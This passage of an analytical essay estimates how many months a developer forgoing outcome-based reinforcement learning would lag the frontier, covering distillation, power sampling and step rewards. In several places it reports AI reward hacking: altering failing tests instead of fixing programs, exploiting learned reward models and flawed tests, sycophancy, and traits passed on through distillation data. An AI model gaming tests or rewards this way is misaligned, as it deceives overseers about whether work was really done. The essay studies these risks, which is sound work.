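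One could compare a newer model's scores with and without reasoning. In the October 2025 table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 142.39 with up to 32,000 tokens of thinking and 137.97 without any. On the model's release day, these scores were 5.5 and 9.4 months behind the frontier, so turning thinking off added 3.9 months of lag. For Claude Opus 4.1, the difference was only 2.1 points, or 1.6 months by division. But both modes use the same RL-trained weights, so a developer that had never used RL would probably do worse than either model without thinking.

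### Diverging trends

The second method uses the whole trend instead of a few models. The frontier has advanced about 1.9 times as fast since April 2024 as it did before. Suppose that a developer without outcome-based RL keeps improving at the old rate, r, while the frontier improves at 1.9r. After t months, the developer has gained rt points. The frontier needed only t / 1.9 months to gain as many, so

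lag = t − t / 1.9 = 0.47t.

The developer falls behind by almost half a month every month. If the lag starts on Epoch AI's break date of 8 April 2024, it reaches about 14 months in September 2026. If it starts with the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, it reaches about 11 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3.1 times, which widens the range of possible lags to 6–20 months.

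This calculation assumes that RL caused all of the acceleration. Epoch AI claims only that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with reasoning models and a greater focus on RL, and even that depends on how the acceleration is dated. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dated the bend in METR's time horizons many times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. The median date was late April 2024, and 95% of the dates were before mid-May, four months before o1-preview. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the bend in METR's data in October 2024 instead, which would fit reasoning models much better. Because these two analyses of the same kind of data differ by half a year, the bend's timing is weak evidence about its cause.

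RL could have caused an acceleration before o1-preview if developers were already using it without long reasoning. A commenter on the same post notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software engineering that people suspected outcome-based RL. Others suggest that cleaner training data was the cause. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers began using more compute at run time, more RL in post-training, and visible reasoning tokens, so the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A developer without RL could still use more compute at run time, but would probably gain less.

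If RL is responsible for only a share s of the acceleration, the developer keeps the rest, and the lag grows by 0.47s months per month. If the lag starts with o1-preview, it reaches about 6 months in September 2026 when s is one half, and between 8 and 9 months when s is three quarters.

There is some direct evidence that models without reasoning training improved faster than the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.64 in April 2024 and GPT-4.1 scored 137.60 a year later, a gain of about 10 points. A developer that kept gaining 10 points a year while the frontier gained 15.5 would have been 8.5 months behind after two years. But if GPT-4.1 benefited from hidden RL, a developer that had really given up RL would not have gained all 10 points.

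### Compute

The third method asks how long the frontier takes to gain as much from ordinary progress as RL gives in one step. Progress in pretraining comes from more computing power and from better methods, which let developers get the same result with less of it. Multiplying the growth of the two gives the growth of "effective compute". The lag is then

lag in years = log(compute-equivalent gain) / log(yearly growth of effective compute).

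Training compute at the frontier grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. For better methods, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates: Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months, a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 times a year from the prices of open models. Taking 5 × 3 = 15 as the yearly growth and 10 as the gain from reasoning training,

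log 10 / log 15 = 0.85 years, or 10.2 months.

Neither number is secure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher figure for better methods by tracking the least compute with which anyone had reached a given level of capability. Multiplying that by 5 makes effective compute grow 300-fold a year:

| Compute-equivalent gain | Lag at 15-fold growth | Lag at 300-fold growth |
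|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 months | 2.3 months |
| 10 | 10.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 100 | 20.4 months | 9.7 months |

The 300-fold figure seems too high for estimating the lag, which depends on how fast the leaders advance. The figure measures how few resources developers need to reach a level that someone has already reached, and followers can distill the leaders' models.

The gain also varies by test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was four times as large on a mock mathematics contest as on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions. At 15-fold growth, a factor of four corresponds to six months, so the choice of test changes the estimated lag by more than half of its central value.

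The answer of 10 months also relies on a growth rate that describes progress in pretraining, but the frontier now advances through RL as well. Before April 2024, the frontier gained 8.3 ECI points a year. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year in that period, a tenfold increase was worth 8.3 × 0.85 = 7.1 points. This is close to the 6.7 points between V3 and R1 and somewhat less than the 9.7 between GPT-4.1 and o3, which is reassuring because the two methods use different data. At the present rate of 15.5 points a year, the frontier gains 7.1 points in about 5.5 months instead of 10. If the gain from RL is still tenfold, 5.5 months is the better estimate of a backward-looking lag in 2026.

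By the same arithmetic, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would also be 5.5 to 10 months behind, so the shortage of compute could account for the whole open-weight lag.

### Could the savings buy more pretraining?

A developer that gave up RL could spend the money on something else, but for the early reasoning models this would have made little difference. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training added less than 20% to their training compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, 20% more of it is equivalent to 0.8 months of progress.

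Developers have since spent much more on RL. If RL took half of a training budget, forgoing it would allow twice as much pretraining, which is equivalent to 3.1 months at 15-fold growth, or about 1.7 at the frontier's present speed. The developer would also save on experiments, which account for most of AI companies' compute. It seems fair to subtract one to three months from the other estimates for these savings, but not more.

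OpenAI's results suggest that pretraining is a poor substitute for outcome-based RL. GPT-4.5 used about six times as much compute as Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, yet it scored 12 ECI points lower than GPT-5. It scored almost exactly the same as GPT-4.1, which came out seven weeks later.

Fully making up for the lack of RL would take about ten times as much pretraining compute, and developers may run out of text before they run out of money. Epoch AI warns that a large compute-equivalent gain can be purely hypothetical, because there isn't enough pretraining data for a run many orders of magnitude larger than xAI's Grok 4. Developers could generate synthetic text, but nobody knows whether a model would improve at the same rate on it.

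### Longer lags on agent tasks

The ECI averages over many kinds of work, including some that RL hardly improves, so the lag may be longer on long autonomous tasks. METR found that GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on such tasks but worse than o1 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Longterm Wiki's *METR's GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*. GPT-4.5 was therefore at least 4.2 months behind at release, because the updated Sonnet was already that old. It was at most 9.5 months behind, because GPT-4o had the longest time horizon of any model when OpenAI released it in May 2024. On the ECI, GPT-4.5 was only 2.4 months behind.

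METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 5 or 6 minutes for GPT-4o and about 2 hours for o3. If OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o, this twentyfold difference is a rough measure of what RL and other post-training added. The two models came out 11 months apart, so a developer that still had only GPT-4o in April 2025 would have been 11 months behind on METR's tasks. This is an upper limit, because a real developer would have improved GPT-4o in other ways during those months.

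The DeepSeek models show a much smaller effect. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), R1 did slightly better than o1-preview on 76 general agent tasks, but on RE-Bench, a test of AI research work, it was only marginally better than V3 and about level with GPT-4o. DeepSeek had trained R1 mainly on problems with short, checkable answers, so the result suggests RL on mathematics does little for research engineering. The software around the models may also have lowered their scores, since METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes V3 as very sensitive to it.

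The method of diverging trends gives longer lags on agent tasks too, but the result depends heavily on one model. *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces METR's original figures:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22.0 minutes |

From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon grew at a rate that would double it every 18 months. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it doubled every 8.5 months. In METR's original data, the frontier's horizon has doubled every 109 days since 2024. A developer whose horizon kept doubling every 8.5 months after September 2024 would have been 14 months behind two years later, and one whose horizon doubled every 18 months would have been 19 months behind. Excluding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the suspicion that Anthropic used outcome-based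 RL for it, therefore adds about five months to the estimated lag.

Giving up RL might set a developer back very little on work that software cannot mark. A commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* guessed in 2025 that horizons would double every 3 to 4 months on well-defined tasks, where developers can apply RL, but only every 7 months on realistic ones. Epoch AI's WeirdML index shows no acceleration, which gives this guess some support. The test allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their RL at such conditions.

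### A one-time setback or a growing lag?

Forgoing outcome-based RL could set a developer back once, by a fixed number of points, or it could slow the developer's progress from then on. If the gap is fixed at G points and the frontier gains R points a year, the lag stays at G / R years. If the developer progresses more slowly than the frontier, the lag keeps growing.

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis points to both, because its line for reasoning models started higher than the one for other models and rose two to three times as fast. If reasoning models gained J points at once, and have since improved by R points a year against r for the developer without RL, then t years later

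lag = t − (rt − J) / R.

This holds once the developer has made up the initial jump (rt > J). Until then, the lag is t, because the frontier passed the developer's level on the day of the jump.

For J, 4 points is a reasonable guess. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 3.9 points more than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model without reasoning training that month. The rates come from a separate, later Epoch AI analysis of the ECI, with data up to September 2026, which estimated 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. The table compares this case with a fixed gap and with diverging trends that start from the same point:

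| Months since o1-preview | Fixed gap of 8 points | Diverging trends, no jump | Jump of 4 points, then diverging trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (April 2025) | 6 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 12 (September 2025) | 6 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 24 (September 2026) | 6 months | 11 months | 17 months |
| 36 (September 2027) | 6 months | 17 months | 24 months |

GPT-4.1's lag in April 2025 was between 3.9 and 7.7 months, depending on the method and the edition of the index. That range is roughly compatible with all three columns, although they are 11 months apart by September 2026. The matched models come from too early in the period for us to tell which column is right.

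The case for a growing lag is that developers have kept increasing the compute they use for RL, by more than tenfold from o1 to o3 alone, and that the frontier has not slowed. If the trends diverge without a jump, the gap reaches about 14 ECI points by September 2026. At 7.1 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the advantage from RL would have grown from the equivalent of about 10 times as much compute to about 100 times. That is a large increase, though developers have also extended RL from mathematics to long programming and office tasks. Leading developers may pull further ahead if their models speed up their research. Epoch AI thinks this effect was noticeable but not game-changing in April 2026, and expects it to grow within a few years.

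The case for a fixed gap is that RL has diminishing returns and its share of the budget cannot grow forever. DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, so it could grow about 27-fold before the two were equal. Once RL is a large share of all training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* similarly argues that if progress sped up because RL was scaled up, it should slow when further scaling becomes harder.

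Even then, the lag in months would keep rising for a while. Suppose the frontier slowed to the old 8.3 points a year when the developer was 14 points behind. The gap would stay at 14 points, but the lag would rise from about 11 months to about 20, because the developer would need about 20 months to reach the level at which the frontier slowed. In a case like this, the score gap is a better measure of the developer's disadvantage than the lag.

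A growing lag also makes the forward-looking lag much longer than the backward-looking one. A developer 14 points behind and gaining 8.3 points a year needs about 20 months to reach today's frontier, although the frontier was at the developer's level only 11 months ago.

### A range for versions (a) and (b)

The matched models all come closest to version (b), since developers normally train chat models on human preferences. In autumn 2026, version (b) would be 5 to 8 months behind if the advantage from RL has stayed at 7 to 10 ECI points since 2025, or 11 to 17 months behind if the advantage has kept growing.

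Version (a) also gives up preference training. This should lower scores only slightly on the kind of tests that make up the ECI. The last RL stage of R1, which added preference rewards, barely changed its scores on contest mathematics and MMLU-Pro but greatly improved its writing and conversation. An extra month or two of lag on the index is a reasonable allowance, but nobody has measured it. Version (a) could be much further behind in conversation.

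| | Version (b) | Version (a) |
|---|---|---|
| General index, fixed advantage from RL | 5 to 8 months | 6 to 10 months |
| General index, growing advantage from RL | 11 to 17 months | 12 to 19 months |
| Long agent tasks, growing advantage from RL | 14 to 19 months | Probably slightly more |

These ranges come from plausible assumptions and have no statistical confidence level. They don't include the one to three months that a developer might regain by spending more on pretraining. For version (b) on the general index, about 10 months is a reasonable single guess. It assumes that RL caused most of the acceleration since 2024 and that the developer uses the savings well. A lag of much more than 24 months is hard to justify by any of these methods, because it would mean that a developer at the frontier in September 2024 had gotten worse since then.

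## Could such a developer shorten the lag by other means?

A developer that forgoes outcome-based RL can try to make up the missing capability by imitating competitors' models (distillation), using more computation at run time, pretraining a larger model, or rewarding good reasoning instead of good results. Distillation has the strongest evidence behind it, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with the reasons for giving up outcome-based RL.

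### Learning from a model that had RL

DeepSeek compared distillation with RL on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy by RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. It fine-tuned another on R1's outputs, about 800,000 examples according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *DeepSeek-R1* gives these success rates for a single attempt:

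| Benchmark | 32B model trained by RL | 32B model imitating R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (contest problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The imitator did better on every test, and its odds of solving an AIME problem were three times as high. But it depended on R1, which was trained using RL on a far larger base model. DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME results, so a 32-billion-parameter model may also be too small to learn by trial and error what R1 learned. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

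A student model doesn't need many examples to start reasoning at length. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%.

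They gained another 6.7 points by making the model reason for longer at run time. When it was about to stop, the software suppressed the stop marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. This raised the score to 56.7%, close to the teacher's 60.0%. The original Qwen model did not reach that score, even when the most common of up to 64 answers was used.

Only 53.6% of the teacher's 1,000 answers were correct, so the student must have learned mostly from how the teacher reasoned. A developer could copy this method without checking the teacher's answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result as evidence that the ability to reason is already latent in a pretrained model. That is plausible for contest mathematics and science questions, the subjects tested, but the result doesn't show that 1,000 examples could teach a model to carry out a long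 software project.

### What distillation does for developers that use it

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways for developers with little compute to catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the followers more than the leaders. Epoch AI doubts that inventing better methods would help the followers more, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute and the leaders can test more of them. Copying helps the leaders too, since they can read the followers' papers. Training on a stronger model's outputs mainly helps developers that lack such a model.

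How much distillation helps depends on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models, the improvement was equivalent to using several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, but multiple orders of magnitude more on MATH. The evidence is weaker for a wider range of skills. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. Epoch AI guesses that the overall gain is several-fold, and warns that distilled models may look better on benchmarks than in other work.

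Copying the leaders' methods does not help a developer that has plenty of compute but has given up outcome-based RL, because that is the method it would need to copy. It could instead distill from an RL-trained model, whose outputs contain what it lacks. If we read "several-fold" as equivalent to 3 to 6 times the compute, and a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 7.1 ECI points, distillation adds 3.4 to 5.5 points. At the frontier's recent pace of 15.5 points a year, that is 2.6 to 4.3 months of progress.

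Kimi K3 is now the main case in the argument over how much of open-weight models' capability comes from distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this would also explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's outputs would contain few examples of those skills.

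This is an inference. Moonshot may instead have left hacking out of the model's training data, or the model may be poor at complex reasoning in general. The pattern also doesn't hold for every open-weight model, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3's performance but is "nothing close to the whole story". Size also contributed, since at 2.8 trillion parameters it was the largest open-weight model yet. He also notes that its preliminary ECI score is exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, which makes a sudden gain from Fable unlikely (although distillation may have helped the earlier models on that line too). Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, also doubts that distillation can explain away the model's performance. These are informed opinions, and measuring the effect would require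 training Kimi K3 again without Claude's outputs.

### The shortest possible lag for an imitator

A developer that relies on distillation cannot start until it has access to the teacher. It then has to collect outputs and train on them. Let D be the total delay in months from the teacher's release to the student's, S the number of points by which the student falls short of the teacher, and r the frontier's gain per month. If the teacher was at the frontier when it came out, the student's score at date t is F(t − D) − S, and with steady progress its lag is

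L = D + S / r.

A developer can collect the outputs quickly. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires about 4 billion tokens of data, and thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A developer that ran 1,000 conversations at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, would collect 4 billion tokens in less than a day and 100 billion in 23 days. Training can take from minutes, as it did for s1, to the three months that Epoch AI assumes for a new full run. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 37 days (1.2 months) before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so if the accusation is true, Moonshot probably collected and used Fable's outputs within that time.

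The shortfall S is harder to estimate. If distillation is worth a factor of six out of the tenfold gain from RL, about 2 points remain. If the advantage from RL has grown to 14 points, as the diverging trends suggest, and distillation passes on half of it, 7 points remain. With r at 1.3 points a month:

| Delay | Shortfall of 2 points | Shortfall of 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 months | 2.7 months | 6.6 months |
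| 3 months | 4.5 months | 8.4 months |

A version (c) developer would be roughly 3 to 8 months behind, compared with 5 to 17 months for version (b). The greatest benefit is that the lag may stop growing, because every new teacher raises the level the student can reach. This holds only while S stays about the same, and Lambert's point about the need for trial and error is a reason to expect S to grow as the leaders extend RL to more kinds of work.

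A student with a better base model than its teacher's could in principle do better than the formula allows. It would get its habits of reasoning from the teacher and its knowledge from its own pretraining. DeepSeek's experiments don't test this, because all of its students were smaller than R1.

The teacher's developer can also lengthen D or increase S on purpose. It can forbid distillation in its terms of use, close suspicious accounts, or offer its best model only to selected customers. It can also hide the model's reasoning and show only the answer. Muennighoff and colleagues could do their experiment because Google's service returned Gemini's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model learns most from. A bare answer from a closed model leaves these out too. A developer that relies on distillation therefore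 needs its competitors to keep tolerating it.

### Does the student pick up the teacher's bad habits?

The safety objection to version (c) is that the student also imitates any shortcuts its teacher learned through RL, such as altering a failing test instead of fixing the program.

The developer can filter what it imitates, using people or software to find and discard examples that contain tampering or false claims of success. It can also restrict distillation to subjects where people can follow every step. Any bad behaviour that gets through should do less harm than it would under RL, because imitation reproduces a behaviour at roughly its rate in the data, whereas RL makes a rewarded behaviour more and more common. But filtering by whether the answer is correct won't work, because a successful shortcut passes that check.

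A more worrying possibility is that traits spread through text in which no reader could find them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the results. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, although the training data never mentioned cats and no filter that looks for signs of the trait in the text would have removed the numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a small Qwen model. Another group found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

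Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If that is right, the risk is lower for a developer that fine-tunes all the weights. Cloud and colleagues also did not see the effect when teacher and student had different base models, which is the usual situation when one developer distills another's model. The obsession came from an instruction, not from RL, so the experiment shows that a filter can miss a trait, but not that a tendency to cheat learned through RL would spread in the same way.

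The evidence from outside the laboratory is only anecdotal. Kimi K3 scored close to Claude on a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and Mowshowitz wonders how much of that is due to distillation. If a student model can pick up this kind of behavior from its teacher model, it can presumably pick up worse traits too.

### Getting more from a model that has only imitated

A developer that wants to avoid RL-trained teachers altogether can try to get better answers from its own model. Karan and Du (2025) do this in *Reasoning with Sampling* without training the model further or checking its answers. They start from the idea that a base model tends to give higher probability to well-reasoned answers, so they try to sample each complete answer x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's probability of giving x and α is 4.

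A common shortcut, called low-temperature sampling, applies the exponent to one token at a time. An invented example with three possible answers, of which B and C begin with the same word, shows the difference:

| Answer | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| B | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| C | 30% | 42% | 19% |

At low temperature the model usually picks the first word shared by B and C, because together they have a 60% chance. Power sampling favours A, the most probable complete answer.

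No one can list all possible answers to calculate these probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate them:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. Software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Software compares the probabilities of the two versions. It accepts a more probable version readily and a less probable one only occasionally, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each.
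4. After ten such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results nearly match RL with a mathematics training set, and exceed it in programming:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

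About three quarters of the improvement in mathematics and programming comes from low temperature alone, which uses no extra rewriting. The RL in this comparison was also modest. After RL, the model averaged 671 tokens per mathematics answer, whereas R1 averaged 8,793 on one set of contests. On a third model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, RL lowered the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so power sampling's large lead there mostly reflects a failed training run. All three models have at most about 7 billion parameters.

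Power sampling made the model write 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With the block size and the number of rewrites unchanged, this multiplier grows in proportion to answer length. At R1's length it would be about 114, or a million tokens per answer. Larger blocks would reduce the number of tokens but make the approximation worse. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) proposes a variant guided by the model's uncertainty. Power sampling requires extra compute for every answer, whereas RL requires a large amount once, during training.

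Power sampling would probably shorten the lag only slightly. Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain from reasoning training to longer reasoning, and power sampling hardly lengthens the answers (679 tokens against 600). If it replaced all of the other half, which is equivalent to about a threefold increase in compute, it would shorten the lag by about 2.6 months. It is also awkward for agents because it revises earlier output, and an agent cannot take back an email it has sent.

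### Turning written solutions into better lessons

The developer can also use the same procedure to improve training data, and then needs to run it only once. Fine-tuning a model on expert solutions can hurt its performance when it would never have written anything like them. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the solutions supplied with the MATH dataset, and its success rate on the harder problems fell from 31.5% to 24.3%.

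They then had the same model rewrite the solutions before training on them. The model is given the expert's solution and part of an answer, and continues the answer in its own words. Software accepts or rejects each version largely according to how probable the text would be for the model without the expert's solution. The rewritten solutions keep the expert's content in wording the model is more likely to produce.

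| Training of the 3B model | Harder MATH problems |
|---|---|
| None | 31.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the original solutions | 24.3% |
| Outcome-based RL | 45.7% |
| Outcome-based RL with access to the solutions | 47.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions | 49.5% |
| The same, followed by outcome-based RL | 54.5% |

For a developer of version (a), this is the most encouraging result so far, because the solutions came with a 2021 dataset and not from a reasoning model. But the comparison is a little unfair to RL, because Karan and colleagues tuned the settings for fine-tuning and used default settings for RL. Adding RL afterwards still brought another 5 points, so the rewritten solutions did not provide all the gains available from RL.

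On medical questions, where correctness is harder to check, the method scored 45.8%, only slightly higher than the 44.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also needs expert solutions, and people have written down far more mathematics than complete records of how they worked through a month-long project.

Rewriting one solution of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, takes about 150,000 tokens by Karan and colleagues' formula, so doing this for all 8,230 training problems would take at most 1.2 billion. A large developer could easily generate that many, and the finished model needs no more compute per token to run. It is unknown whether the gain would carry over to a frontier model, so there is no sound way to convert it into months of lag.

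### A larger base model

If the developer spent its RL budget on pretraining instead, it would recover perhaps one to three months, as estimated above, but a larger model is slower and more expensive to run. A better design might recover more. Moonshot claims that changes to Kimi K3's architecture, training and data made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2. By the same conversion as before, that is worth 2.8 ECI points, or 2.2 months. But Epoch AI's condition applies here too. Competitors can adopt a better architecture, and once they do, the developer without RL is as far behind as before.

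### Rewarding steps instead of results

A developer could keep RL but reward each reasoning step that people approve of, regardless of the final answer. An attempt that reached the right answer through tampering would then receive no reward for the tampering. The technique normally uses a process reward model, which learns from examples of good and bad steps to score new ones.

DeepSeek tried using a learned reward model to score each reasoning step, but gave it up for three reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because models did not label steps reliably enough and people cannot label enough of them. Finally, models in training learn to exploit this kind of reward model, as they do other learned reward models.

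The scale of RL makes human labelling impractical. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. If a person needed ten minutes to judge the steps in each, the work would take almost 900,000 hours, or more than 400 working years. A developer could have people judge a small sample and train a reward model on their judgments, but that brings back the problem of the model in training exploiting the reward model.

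DeepSeek did find process reward models useful for choosing among several finished answers and guiding a search. It also tried to train a model on the results of tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to judge unfinished answers. Search helped at run time, but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the model. DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not prove these methods unworkable, but the failures also give no reason to lower the estimate of the lag.

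### Which substitutes still count as forgoing outcome-based RL?

Most of these methods are compatible with giving up outcome-based RL, but a small change in how the developer uses them can bring outcomes back into training:

| Substitute | Versions that allow it | What would bring outcomes back in |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from RL-trained models | (c) only | The teacher's training already used them |
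| Fine-tuning on rewritten human solutions | (a), (b), (c) | Discarding rewrites with a wrong final answer |
| Power sampling or majority voting | (a), (b), (c) | Training on answers that passed a check |
| More pretraining | (a), (b), (c) | Using text written by RL-trained models |
| Rewards for steps that people approve | (b) and (c), if approval counts as a preference | Approving a step because it led to a correct answer |

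Checking answers at run time is a borderline case. A developer might have its model write 20 programs and give the user the one that passes the tests. This doesn't change the weights, so it is not outcome-based RL. But if one of the 20 passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests, the selection will favour it just as RL would. Unlike RL, though, this selection doesn't make the model more likely to write such a program next time.
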